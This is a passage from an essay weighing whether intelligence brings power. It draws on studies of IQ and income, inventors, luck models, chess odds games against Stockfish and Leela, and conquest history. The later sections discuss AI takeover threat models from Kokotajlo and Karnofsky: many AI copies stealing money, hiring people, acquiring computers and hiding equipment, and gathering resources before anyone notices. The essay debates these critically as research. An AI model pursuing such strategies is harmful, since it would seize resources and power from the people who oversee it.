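These add up to 0.32, so about a fifth of the correlation remains unexplained. Wealth contributes three times as much as IQ. But the IQ row leaves out any help a high IQ gives in getting an education, which counts under schooling.

IQ explains little of the similarity between fathers' and sons' incomes because income is only weakly correlated with IQ in each generation. A post on Econlib illustrates this with "IQ clones", sons who have exactly the same IQ as their fathers. Suppose IQ and income correlate at 0.3 in both generations. If a father's income is one standard deviation above average, the best guess for his IQ, and so for his son's, is 0.3 standard deviations above average. The best guess for the son's income is then 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09,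 standard deviations above average, which is less than a quarter of the observed 0.4. With more realistic assumptions about heredity, Bowles and Gintis put the part due to genes for IQ at about 0.01. They had concluded in an earlier working paper that this part would be very small even if IQ were highly heritable.

The Econlib post also objects that Bowles and Gintis measured income inconsistently. Their figure for the effect of IQ seems to come from studies of a single year's earnings, which fluctuate. If one year's income correlates with long-run income at 0.8, the correlation between IQ and long-run income is 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or 0.375, and the clones' incomes would correlate at 0.14. That larger figure is still only about a third of the total, and it would be lower for real sons, who resemble their fathers in IQ less than clones would.

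So inherited IQ can't be the main reason why rich parents have rich children, but intelligence may still help the person who has it a great deal. If IQ were distributed by lottery at birth, it would contribute nothing to the correlation between parents' and children's incomes, yet it could still decide everyone's income. The correlation is also a poor measure of fairness. Jencks and Tach (2005) point out that equal opportunity would reduce both inherited and total inequality. The correlation depends on the ratio of the two, so it might go up or down.

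### Inventors in America and Finland

Inventors are a better test of the personal claim than high earners, because inventing clearly requires thought and patent offices keep records. *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), by the economist Alex Bell and colleagues, linked American patents to tax records. Children whose parents were in the top 1% for income were ten times as likely to become inventors as children whose parents earned less than the median.

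Bell and colleagues also had maths scores from about age eight for children who had attended New York City's public schools. Children with high scores were more likely to become inventors, but high scorers from poor families seldom did. Differences in these early scores accounted for less than a third of the gap in invention rates between rich and poor children. Scores from later grades accounted for more of it, because poorer children fell further behind as they got older.

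Bell and colleagues think that much of the rest comes from exposure to inventors. Children who moved to a place with many inventors in one technology became more likely to patent in that same technology. Girls became more likely to do so if the local inventors were women, but not if they were men. General ability can't easily explain this pattern, since it wouldn't steer children towards their neighbours' particular technology.

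The economists Philippe Aghion, Ufuk Akcigit, Ari Hyytinen and Otto Toivanen seemed to find the opposite when they linked patents to the Finnish army's intelligence tests. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The social origins of inventors* (2017), they report that IQ accounted for 66% of the variation captured by their model of who becomes an inventor, and parents' education for 16%. For doctors and lawyers, parents' education accounted for the largest share, at 40% and 53% respectively.

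A trait that accounts for 66% of what the model captures may still account for very little of the total variance. Only about 1.2% of Finnish men in the team's later data became inventors, and it's very hard to predict which individuals will do something so rare. Suppose that 5% of men in the top tenth for IQ invent something, compared with 0.8% of everyone else. Men in the top tenth would then be more than six times as likely to invent, but being in that group would explain only about 1.3% of the variance.

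The shares also depend on which variables the model includes. An earlier draft, *Living the American Dream in Finland* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2016), included each person's own education, which accounted for 81.7% of the explained variation, while IQ accounted for 16.8%. As in the studies of wages, the model probably attributed to education some of what IQ had made possible.

The two teams were also explaining different things. Bell and colleagues asked why rich children invent more often than poor ones, while the Finnish figure is about why some individuals invent and others don't. Imagine a country where a tenth of rich children and a tenth of poor children are very bright:

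| Inventors per 1,000 | Rich | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Very bright children | 40 | 20 |
| Other children | 4 | 2 |

A bright child is ten times as likely as other children to become an inventor, while a rich child is only twice as likely as a poor one. But brightness explains none of the gap in invention between rich and poor children, because both groups have the same share of bright children. Two research teams could therefore both be right if one reported that ability matters most and the other that it doesn't explain the gap.

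The age at testing matters too. The Finnish men were tested at about twenty, twelve years older than the New York children, so their upbringing had had longer to affect their scores. The Finnish team tried to limit this effect by using only the visuospatial part of the test, in which people complete patterns, because schooling seems to affect visuospatial skill less than verbal skill. Finland also has free universities and less income inequality than America, so bright children from poor families should find it easier to use their ability there.

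Yet Finnish children of the highest-earning parents were also about ten times as likely to become inventors as children of the lowest-earning parents. Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2023) call this an enigma in *Parental Education and Invention*. Among the 1.45 million people they studied, 9,844 of them inventors, the link with parents' income shrank greatly once they accounted for parents' education.

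Educated parents might have cleverer children, so the team looked for something that affected the parents' education but not their ability. They used the distance from a parent's birthplace to the nearest university when the parent was nineteen. Finland opened several universities in new places during those years, and politics largely determined where. A teenager with a new university nearby was more likely to get a degree than an equally able teenager elsewhere. By comparing the children of such parents, the team estimated that having a parent with a master's degree raised the chance of becoming an inventor by about 3.3 percentage points, when the average chance was 0.67%.

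This is good evidence that family matters in a way that inherited ability can't explain, though the exact size of the effect is less certain. The estimate applies to families in which distance decided whether a parent got the degree, and it is twice as large as the simple difference between children with and without such a parent. Places near universities also differ from remote ones in other ways, although the team adjusted for local incomes and education. Only 6% of people in the data had a parent with a master's degree, which helps explain how the effect could be large for them and still account for little of the variation among all Finns. The effect became much weaker after Finland replaced its selective schools with comprehensive ones in the 1970s, which suggests that school policy can change how much a child's family matters.

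### Genes and upbringing

Behavioural geneticists object to studies of family background because parents give their children genes as well as money and schooling. A researcher who finds that doctors' children do well may be mistaking inherited ability for privilege. Researchers use twin and adoption studies to try to separate the two.

Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary between people. Both kinds normally grow up in the same home. In a 1976 study of white American men who had served in the armed forces, the economist Paul Taubman found that earnings correlated at 0.54 between identical twins and 0.30 between fraternal twins. The standard calculation goes like this:

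1. Identical twins are more alike by 0.54 − 0.30, or 0.24. If both kinds of twins have equally similar upbringings, the extra half of their genes must be responsible.
2. All the genes together should therefore account for twice as much, or 48% of the variance.
3. Identical twins' resemblance comes from genes and shared upbringing. Taking 48% from 54% leaves 6% for upbringing.
4. The other 46% comes from whatever twins don't share, including illness, chance meetings, different choices and errors in the data.

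These figures suggest that the family home matters surprisingly little, but they may attribute some environmental effects to genes. This would happen if people treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, or if identical twins influence each other more.

Adoption studies provide a separate check. The economist Bruce Sacerdote (2007) studied Korean children whom an adoption agency had placed with American families almost at random. Children placed with more educated parents and in smaller families did better in education, income and health. The shared home explained only 14% of the variation in how much education the adoptees got, but 35% of the variation in how selective their colleges were. In Sweden, Anders Björklund, Mikael Lindahl and Erik Plug (2006) found that both biological and adoptive parents helped to predict adoptees' education and earnings. A later Swedish study by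 Sandra Black and colleagues found that adoptive parents mattered much more than biological parents for wealth, as one would expect, since parents can leave wealth to their children.

The geneticists are right that a plain comparison of rich and poor families exaggerates the effects of money and upbringing. But this gives limited support to the view that intelligence decides outcomes, because genes also affect health, temperament, looks and skin colour. Bowles and Gintis estimated from twin data that genes of all kinds account for about 0.12 of the correlation in earnings between parents and children, roughly ten times the part they traced to genes for IQ. Collins stresses that this leaves a substantial genetic component to explain. The sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a country that refused to send red-haired children to school. Those children would have lower reading scores because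 of the law, but a twin study would correctly report a genetic effect.

These methods can detect only the effects of differences that exist among the families studied. Agencies screen adoptive parents, so few adoptees grow up in severe poverty. Twins who grow up together live in the same country, so a study of American twins can't show how they would have fared in Bangladesh.

### Equal scores in unequal countries

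The International Mathematical Olympiad allows a fairly direct comparison between countries. Each country sends up to six teenagers, who all face the same six problems, each worth seven points. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) traced the later careers of all 4,710 people who took part from 1981 to 2000. Contestants with higher scores were more likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics, and they published more and received more citations.

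Contestants from low-income countries published 34% fewer mathematics papers and received 56% fewer citations than contestants from high-income countries with the same score.

A teenager who reaches the same score with less coaching is probably more talented, so comparing contestants with equal scores probably understates the real gap. Agarwal and Gaule also regard their figures as a lower bound on the disadvantage of coming from a poor country, since anyone who gets to the Olympiad has already overcome many obstacles. The data exclude children with the same potential who never had a good maths teacher.

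Some of the missing mathematicians may have done something else useful. In a passage quoted in Mother Jones' *Too Much of the World's Math Talent Is Going to Waste*, Agarwal and Gaule say that contestants from developing countries were slightly more likely to take a doctorate in another subject, but not by nearly enough to make up the difference. They couldn't rule out valuable careers outside research. Their data would count a brilliant engineer or minister as a loss, so the figures measure lost mathematics better than lost success.

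They estimate that closing the gap would raise the contestants' total output by about 10% in papers and 17% in citations. The increase looks modest partly because half of the contestants already came from rich countries. The Olympiad results fit poorly with the view that either talent or circumstances must be decisive. Talent measured in a few hours at eighteen predicts research decades later, but much of it still goes unused in poorer countries.

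### Luck in a large contest

In Taubman's data, 46% of the variance in earnings came from things that identical twins raised together didn't share. Luck must be part of this, but so are personal choices and errors in the records. Nobody has found a clean way to separate them.

The economist Robert Frank asked a different question in his book *Success and Luck* (2016). How much luck does it take to decide who wins? InvestmentNews' *Here's how much luck really plays a part in your wealth* describes his simulation, in which every contestant gets a random score for skill and another for luck. Skill counts for 98% of the result and luck for 2%. An example with scores from 0 to 100 shows how it works:

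1. Ann has a skill score of 99.9 and average luck, 50. Her result is 0.98 × 99.9 + 0.02 × 50, or 98.9.
2. Ben has a skill score of 99 and excellent luck, 99. His result is 0.98 × 99 + 0.02 × 99, or 99.
3. The highest result wins, so Ben beats Ann although she is more skilled.

With 1,000 contestants, the most skilled person won only 22% of the time. With 100,000, that fell to 6%. A larger contest has more people like Ben, who are almost as good as the best, and one of them will probably be very lucky.

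But luck can add only two points, so it can't make up for a skill gap much larger than that, and the winner is always one of the most skilled. So the executives who impressed Yudkowsky could all have been very able, even if they rose above many equally able people by luck.

A Cato Institute review of Frank's book describes a real piano competition with 30 contestants. The three prizewinners' careers took off. The reviewer suggests that any of the other 27 might have had one of those careers if one or two jurors had felt slightly differently.

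Frank chose the 2% himself, so his simulation can't show how much luck matters in real careers. The same is true of a better-known model by Alessandro Pluchino, Alessio Biondo and Andrea Rapisarda, *Talent vs Luck* (2018). It gives 1,000 imaginary people talent scores between 0 and 1, most close to the average of 0.6. Everyone starts with 10 units of money, and lucky and unlucky events arrive at random over a forty-year career. An unlucky event halves a person's money. A lucky event doubles it, but only if the person takes advantage of it, and the chance of that equals their talent score.

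In one run described by Silicon Canals, a technology news site, the richest person had a talent of 0.61 and ended with 2,560 units, after eight more doublings than halvings. The most talented person, at 0.89, ended with 0.625 units, after four more halvings than doublings. The run shows that a population with ordinary differences in talent can end up with enormous differences in wealth.

The model doesn't show how much of real wealth comes from luck, because its result follows from its rules. Talent can't help people avoid bad luck, look for opportunities or insure themselves. The result also depends on the number of events. Suppose half of all events are lucky. Each event then puts someone with a talent of 0.89 ahead of someone with 0.61 by an average of 0.14 doublings. After ten events the average lead is 1.4 doublings, which is small compared with the random variation, so the more talented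 person is ahead only about 60% of the time. After 1,000 events the average lead is 140 doublings, and the more talented person is almost always ahead. A modeller can therefore get nearly any answer by changing the number of events.

### How early luck lasts

Luck matters more because it often doesn't even out over a career. The sociologist Robert Merton explained why in a 1968 essay. Drawing on interviews with Nobel laureates, he argued that when a famous scientist and an unknown one publish together, or make the same discovery separately, the famous one gets most of the credit. He called this the "Matthew effect", after a line in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. Fame then attracts money, students and attention, which lead to more discoveries. Merton compared scientists who just miss out on recognition to the occupant of an imaginary forty-first chair in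 the French Academy, which has only forty seats.

A simple model shows how far this process, cumulative advantage, can separate people of equal ability. Two equally good scientists start with one grant each. Each new grant goes to one of them at random, with a probability equal to that scientist's share of the grants so far. The winner of the first new grant then has two of the three, and so has a 67% chance of winning the next. In the long run, every division of the grants is equally likely, so there is a 20% chance that one scientist ends up with at least nine-tenths of them.

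Real scientists differ in ability, and history happens only once, so it's hard to know whether a famous person would be famous again if everything started over. Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested the same question with songs in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They set up a website where 14,341 people, mostly teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. Their downloads served as a measure of each song's quality, meaning how much people liked it without knowing what others thought. The researchers divided the rest at random into eight "worlds". Each world started with no downloads, and its visitors could see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

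In all eight worlds, popular songs became more popular and unpopular ones less popular than among people who chose independently. Different songs also became hits in different worlds. "Lockdown", which ranked 26th of the 48 songs for quality, came first in one world and fortieth in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, and success became more unequal and less predictable when they listed the songs in order of popularity instead of placing them at random.

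A follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested whether false popularity could become real. The experimenters inverted the rankings, so that 12,207 new visitors saw the least popular songs listed as the most popular. Most songs kept gaining or losing downloads in line with their false rankings, but the very best songs eventually recovered their popularity.

Unlike a song, a person can improve after a bad start, and some people's work can be tested by more than whether others like it. Cumulative advantage is probably weaker where results are easy to check. For example, a bridge can fall down even if its designer is famous, and mathematicians can verify a proof by someone unknown if they read it. But Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be much stronger in real markets, which have advertising and critics, than on their website.

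Comparing people who narrowly won a contest with people who narrowly lost it is the closest researchers can get to rerunning a life with different luck. Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt (2018) compared young Dutch researchers whose grant applications had scored just above or just below the cutoff. Their scores were nearly identical, so luck largely decided who won a grant. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners collected more than twice as much research money as the narrow losers, partly because losers stopped applying.

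Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang (2019) made a similar comparison among American medical researchers, and found that narrow losers were more likely than narrow winners to drop out of the funding system. But the losers who stayed went on to publish more highly cited papers than the narrow winners did. This was partly because the less determined losers had left, but Wang and colleagues calculated that such selection couldn't explain the whole difference.

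## Can greater intelligence make up for fewer resources?

People differ too little in intelligence to show what a far superior mind could do with very few resources. Chess more directly tests the claim that a superior machine could overcome such a disadvantage. In an odds game, the stronger player starts with pieces missing, so players can vary skill and resources separately and see how each affects who wins. Computers have easily beaten the best humans for about twenty years, so people can play these games against a superior machine.

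Chess players measure skill by Elo rating. A master has a rating of about 2200, and the very best humans are above 2800. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, that player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal players expect 0.5 each. A lead of 200 points raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.76, and a lead of 400 raises it to 0.91. The formula also works backwards, so results against an opponent of known strength give an estimate of a player's rating.

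### An amateur with an extra queen

In 2023 titotal, the physicist and blogger who disputed Yudkowsky's claim about the falling apple, described a series of games against Stockfish 14 in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*. Stockfish is a free chess program with an estimated rating of 3549, and titotal's rating was about 1100. For a gap of 2,449 points, the rating formula gives the human about 1 chance in 1.3 million in a normal game. titotal then made Stockfish start with fewer pieces.

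| Stockfish plays without | Games | titotal's win rate | Equivalent rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A queen | 10 | 90% | 3930 |
| Two bishops | 4 reported | 50% | 3549 |
| A rook | about 50 | 2% | 2870 |

The last column shows the rating a player with no extra pieces would need to do as well against Stockfish. Winning 90% of games means nine wins for each loss, and 400 × log₁₀ 9 is 382, so with the extra queen titotal played like someone rated about 382 points above Stockfish. For the rook, titotal gives a rating of 2750, which fits a win rate of 1%, but one win in about 50 games is 2%, which gives 2870.

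Four games are too few to say much about the bishops, because two wins and two losses are consistent with a true win rate anywhere from 7% to 93%. The result for the queen is much clearer, because a player with only a tiny chance of winning each game would almost never win nine out of ten.

titotal won by playing safely and exchanging pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, and a bishop or knight 3, a full army is worth 39 points and an army without a queen 30. The human therefore starts with 30% more. If the players exchange all their bishops and knights, the totals fall to 27 and 18, and the human has 50% more. Fewer pieces also means fewer traps. An extra rook helps less at first because it starts in the corner and usually matters late in the game. By the time titotal could use it, Stockfish had often won back most of the difference.

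Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity fighting a superior AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and thought it pointless to discuss how the game would go. In reply, titotal said that an amateur with an extra queen can beat a grandmaster, and that some deficits are too large for any amount of intelligence to overcome.

But the value of an extra piece depends on who has it. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who thinks an extra knight is worth around 1,000 rating points to an international master (the title below grandmaster), 600 to a decent club player, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. As a child, titotal often lost to their father, a much better player, despite having an extra queen. People need some skill to use their resources, which is a reason to doubt that skill and resources can simply be added together.

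### A program that expects mistakes

Readers soon objected that Stockfish was a poor model of a clever player in a weak position, because it chooses moves as if its opponent will play perfectly. Suppose it is a queen down and has two possible moves. After the first, any sensible amateur would beat it, though a perfect player would need 60 moves to do so. After the second, a perfect player would win in 20 moves by finding one obscure reply, but anyone who missed that reply would lose. If only one amateur in ten would find it, the second move wins 90% of the time against amateurs. Stockfish would choose the first because it delays defeat for longer. Some readers predicted that a program designed to exploit human mistakes would do far better.

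The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero, another free program, built a version to play with some of its pieces missing. They began by adjusting the ordinary program to expect a weaker opponent. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* reports that in early 2024 the version without a queen performed at a rating of about 1800 in games of moderate length on Lichess, a free chess website whose ratings run higher than official ones. The program played worse when it started with more pieces missing. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that without its bishops it often moved as though they were still on the board.

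The volunteers then trained versions of Leela specially for odds games. Kaufman's *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* reports between 100,000 and 500,000 training games for each version. In these games, Leela started with pieces missing and played against programs that had learned to imitate human players. The two sides never swapped colours, so each version learned how to play from behind with one colour and how humans play with the other.

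Leela chooses a move by exploring what might follow, but at queen odds, searching longer eventually made it play worse. It found better replies for its opponent and so rejected traps that would have worked on a human. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) solved this by limiting how well the opponent plays in the search. The program explores the opponent's replies normally for a short time and records how often it has tried each one. After that, it keeps sampling replies in the same proportions, even if some prove to be blunders, while it continues to improve its own moves. The table gives win rates at queen odds against one fixed opponent.

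| Positions examined per move | Ordinary search | Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Increasing the number of positions searched from 800 to 20,000 made the program weaker with ordinary search, but much stronger when the search used a realistic model of its opponent's limits.

### How much Leela can give away

Kaufman, who runs the odds programs on his home computers, replied to Restrepo (2025) in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* in March 2025. He estimated that in games of at least ten minutes a side, a player needed a Lichess rating of about 2520, or roughly 2355 on the official scale, to break even against Leela without its queen. titotal's Lichess rating for such games was 1600, which would give an expected score of about 0.5% against Leela, compared with 90% against Stockfish at the same handicap.

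Stockfish without its queen had performed like a player rated about 720. Leela did about 1,600 points better, although it is no stronger than Stockfish at ordinary chess. The figure is rough, because it depends on ten games by one amateur and the time limits may have differed, but no reasonable correction would remove a gap that large. Even small gaps in practice seem to matter. Kaufman (2025) reported that in faster games, Leela was about 160 points weaker with the black pieces, which it had never played in training. White's first-move advantage explains some of that difference.

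With smaller handicaps, Leela beats the best players in the world at blitz, in which each side has only a few minutes. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest blitz players alive, lost 14 to 2 with an extra knight. That was still better than the 4% that players in the world's top 50 had scored in 80 earlier games against the same version (Kaufman, 2025, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*). Nakamura later lost 9.5 to 4.5 with an extra rook, and Kaufman says he was surprised that the larger handicap didn't help more (2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). Leela avoids the exchanges that had worked for titotal because, as Kaufman explains, being behind 9 to 8 in material is better than being behind 5 to 4.

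Christopher Whittington, who has written chess programs since 1980, doubts that such games prove anything. In *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026), he objects that humans make silly errors when they have only a few minutes, and asks for games of at least half an hour. Kaufman agrees that Leela's rating would be several hundred points lower in slow games.

A tournament in Jerusalem in November 2025 had already tested this. Each player had 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move, and could win prize money. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that in 31 games in which Leela started without a rook, it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against players with an average rating of 2166. By the Elo formula, that 71% score puts Leela 155 points above them, at 2321. In blitz with the same handicap, it had performed at 2909 against some of the world's best players, so the extra thinking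 time was worth nearly 600 points to the humans. Even with that time, they had to play extremely well to win, with an accuracy of at least 97% as measured by Stockfish.

Much of the other evidence comes from casual games on Lichess. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* collects results for fourteen handicaps, and its compiler thinks they make Leela look stronger than it is, because people who start winning often stop or choose a harder handicap, while people who keep losing carry on. Many also copy Leela's fast pace and play worse than usual. A commenter added that people may resign too soon because the games don't affect their ratings. The compiler guessed that these effects inflate Leela's ratings by a couple of hundred points. Even at 200 points below Kaufman's estimate of 2355, Leela would still beat most club players when playing without its queen.

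Leela loses when it is far enough behind. One commenter on the Lichess data, who had played perhaps fifteen normal games of chess, lost several games with an extra queen and gave up. The same person won within about nine games when Leela played without its bishops and knights. Once a few more pieces were gone, Leela had so few possible moves that a beginner could check each one for danger. Much better players can learn to beat Leela at smaller handicaps with practice. In March 2026, Leela's operators offered $300 to the first strong player to win a blitz match in which Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that masters and grandmasters played over 400 games at the slower of the two speeds allowed. Only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong came out ahead, by 20 to 14, after losing more games than he won on his first day.

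titotal was therefore right that some deficits are too large, but wrong about where the limit lies. There is no fixed rate at which intelligence makes up for missing resources. In chess, the rate depends heavily on how well the stronger player can predict the weaker one's mistakes.

### Small armies and large empires

Rationalists have turned to the European conquests of the sixteenth century for evidence from outside games. In "Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover" (2020), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, described three men who took control of large regions with tiny forces. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor, Atahualpa, in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized Goa, Malacca and Hormuz between 1510 and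 1515, giving Portugal control of much of the Indian Ocean trade.

Kokotajlo argued that these men had an advantage over their opponents in technology and strategic cunning, but not an overwhelming one. They also knew little about the places they invaded, and they fought among themselves. He thought that their winning from such a weak start made it less absurd to suppose that an AI could. He said he was not a historian and that a few cases couldn't prove anything about AI.

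Historians have spent decades disputing the story that a few brilliant Spaniards defeated the Aztecs. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), emphasises the Spaniards' native allies. The Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, sheltered Cortés after the Aztecs drove him out of Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men. When he returned to besiege the city, he had fewer than a thousand Spaniards and many tens of thousands of native soldiers. If he had 900 Spaniards and 90,000 allies, about 1% of his army would have been Spanish.

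Smallpox reached the Aztec capital before the siege and killed many of its people, including the new emperor. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed an earlier emperor, and his sons had just fought a civil war over the succession when Pizarro arrived. Restall also warns that much of the traditional story comes from the conquerors. They wrote to the Spanish crown to ask for rewards, so they had good reason to exaggerate what they had done and leave out who had helped them.

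A defender of Kokotajlo can reply that winning allies takes intelligence, and that an AI might win them too. Cortés did exploit the Aztecs' quarrels with their neighbours, and Spain, not Tlaxcala, ended up ruling Mexico. But the Tlaxcalans had their own reasons to attack the Aztecs, and they could see how useful steel swords and horses would be. During the siege, it would have been hard to tell whether the Spaniards were using the Tlaxcalans or the Tlaxcalans were using them.

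After readers raised the importance of disease, Kokotajlo added that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos and disruption. Afonso is his strongest case against the disease explanation, since Europe and Asia had shared diseases for centuries and no epidemic weakened Afonso's opponents. But Afonso had heavily armed ships, took ports rather than inland empires, and failed to capture Aden in 1513. Three famous successes are also a biased sample, because other expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four are known to have reached Mexico alive.

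These cases are poor evidence about intelligence itself, because there is no reason to think the Spanish were born cleverer than the Aztecs or the Incas. They had better equipment and useful experience. Pizarro knew that Cortés had taken an emperor hostage, while Atahualpa had apparently never heard of Mexico and walked into much the same trap. Like Leela, Pizarro had some idea of how his opponent would behave, while Atahualpa had almost no idea what Pizarro would do. The cases also show that a small force can win by gaining control of other people's resources, which is impossible in chess.

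### Numbers instead of genius

In "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined" (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued that AI might not need superior intelligence to defeat humanity. He asked what would happen if there were a great many machines that were only about as capable as people.

Training a model takes far more computation than running it. Suppose training takes 10^30 arithmetic operations, and running one copy at human speed takes 10^14 a second. The computing power used for training could run a single copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million copies for a year. Karnofsky's estimate was several hundred million, which is about the population of the United States. He thought that so many copies, if they worked together against people, could earn or steal money, pay humans to do physical work and acquire more computers. He thought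 they could eventually have their own equipment in places that people couldn't easily attack.

Karnofsky's argument is easier to accept than Yudkowsky's early essays because it doesn't require a machine to outthink everyone on Earth. But it also supports much of what the critics say. The copies are themselves a resource, so in his story the machines win by closing the gap in resources rather than by using greater intelligence to overcome it. They would also start out on computers that people had built and paid for, and would need those people to keep supplying electricity, even if the owners lost their legal authority. And if some copies sided with people, both sides would have large numbers.

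The world differs from chess in ways that help each side. titotal acknowledges that secrets, betrayals, new technology and a much wider choice of strategies favour the more intelligent party. The beginner's victory over a depleted Leela supports the point about strategies, since superior thinking helped little when there were few moves to choose from. A machine might also gather resources for years before anyone realised it was an opponent, whereas a chess player knows that a game has begun.

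But an AI fighting people could be at a much greater disadvantage than a missing queen. titotal imagines people discovering a hostile AI early, while it still depends on them for power and computers, and all the world's armed forces opposing it. In that situation, titotal writes, it is "somewhat hard to outthink a missile". Leela also became good at odds games by playing hundreds of thousands of them under fixed rules against imitations of its opponents. An AI could learn a great deal about people from their writing, but it couldn't fight the same war 400,000 times to find out which tricks work.

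## Does power come from intelligence or from other people's cooperation?

Leaders need voters and soldiers to agree to cooperate, unlike chess players, who can move their pieces at will. In May 2026 Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews leading AI researchers, argued that games such as Go and Diplomacy have given people the wrong idea of power, because they reward strategic reasoning and leave out most of what makes anyone powerful in real life.

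*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026) starts with a conversation in which someone asked Patel to define intelligence. He gave the usual answer, an ability to achieve goals in many domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel realised he had more or less defined intelligence as power, and that by his definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

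With that definition, intelligence brings power only because the word already means power. Patel also considered a narrower meaning, skill with abstract ideas, which is close to g. With this meaning, the claim could be false, and it looks false because physicists don't run the world. He guessed that extreme power might be even less closely linked to this kind of intelligence than to height.

Legg and Hutter's definition partly avoids this dilemma. They score an agent across a wide range of environments, whereas Stalin succeeded in one, the Soviet Communist Party. His success there is poor evidence of how he would have done as a chemist or a shipwrecked sailor. A record of success also reflects a person's position as well as their ability. A president who leaves office loses command of the army without becoming less intelligent.

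Patel thinks power comes mainly from the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to work with you, and far less from cleverness. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and that government gives him authority. Patel accepts that a digital mind could have Trump's skills and drives, but companies are training AI for valuable tasks such as coding, which he thinks has little to do with gaining power. He expects automated firms to beat their competitors in ordinary capitalist ways, and doesn't expect a single AI to outthink everyone.

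One reader asked in reply whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Intelligence can matter a great deal even if the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent. Suppose power depends equally on intelligence, charm and ambition, and these traits are unrelated and each follow a bell curve. The most powerful person in a population of a million would then have an IQ of about 142 on average, and about 2,500 people would be more intelligent. So the fact that physicists don't run the world is weaker evidence against the importance of intelligence than it seems.

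Other readers argued that an AI wouldn't need to win anyone's trust, because it could copy itself. A human leader has to bring together people with different abilities and aims. Thousands of nearly identical copies might share one aim from the start, and each might combine a physicist's knowledge with a politician's feel for people. If the copies did share an aim, they would cooperate with one another. But, like the copies in Karnofsky's argument, they would still depend on people for electricity, unless they could run the power stations themselves or force people to do it.

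### How clever are powerful people?

Economists have used the Swedish army's tests of conscripts to measure the intelligence of politicians and executives. In "Who Becomes a Politician?" (2017), Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues studied Sweden's local politicians and members of parliament. On average, the politicians had scored higher than the people they represented, both on the intelligence test and in psychologists' ratings of their leadership potential. They had also outscored their own siblings, so their advantage can't come only from growing up in privileged families. The politicians came from rich and poor homes in roughly the same proportions as everyone else.

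Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer (2018) did the same for chief executives, using data on 1.3 million men. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% for intelligence, an IQ of about 114, and in the top 5% for a combination of intelligence, noncognitive ability and height. Swedish executives stood out more for intelligence than for height, so Patel's guess about height is wrong for them.

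But Adams and colleagues also counted the men who had the same qualities and didn't get the job. More than a hundred times as many managers had a better combination of traits than the median large-company chief executive but never ran a large company during the study period. Yudkowsky's impressions of executives at a party couldn't include such a count. Ability seems to help people become candidates for powerful positions, while boards, voters and chance determine who gets them.

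Too much intelligence might even put followers off. John Antonakis, Robert House and Dean Simonton (2017) tested 379 managers and asked their colleagues to rate their leadership. The ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell. One explanation is that very clever managers propose solutions their colleagues can't follow. The study measured colleagues' opinions, not results, and a machine could presumably learn to explain itself simply. Still, the study gives some reason to doubt what another of Patel's readers seemed to assume, that ten extra IQ points would always make a politician more effective.

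### Elephants and mice

The computer scientist Ernest Davis had raised a similar objection about machines twelve years earlier in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He accused Bostrom of assuming that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom had observed that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans spectacular power over the physical world. Davis replied that a much larger increase had taken place before humans appeared and had no such effect. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to compare with a person as a person compares with a mouse. Davis asked what would happen if it compared as an elephant does with a mouse instead. Elephants don't rule over mice, even though their brains are roughly ten thousand times as heavy.

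Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015) that Bostrom had never claimed that more intelligence always brings a matching increase in power. MIRI added that the claim would be trivial if "intelligence" simply named a kind of power. It then proposed using the word in roughly that way, to mean the kind of power that doesn't depend on physical strength or on the details of a particular environment.

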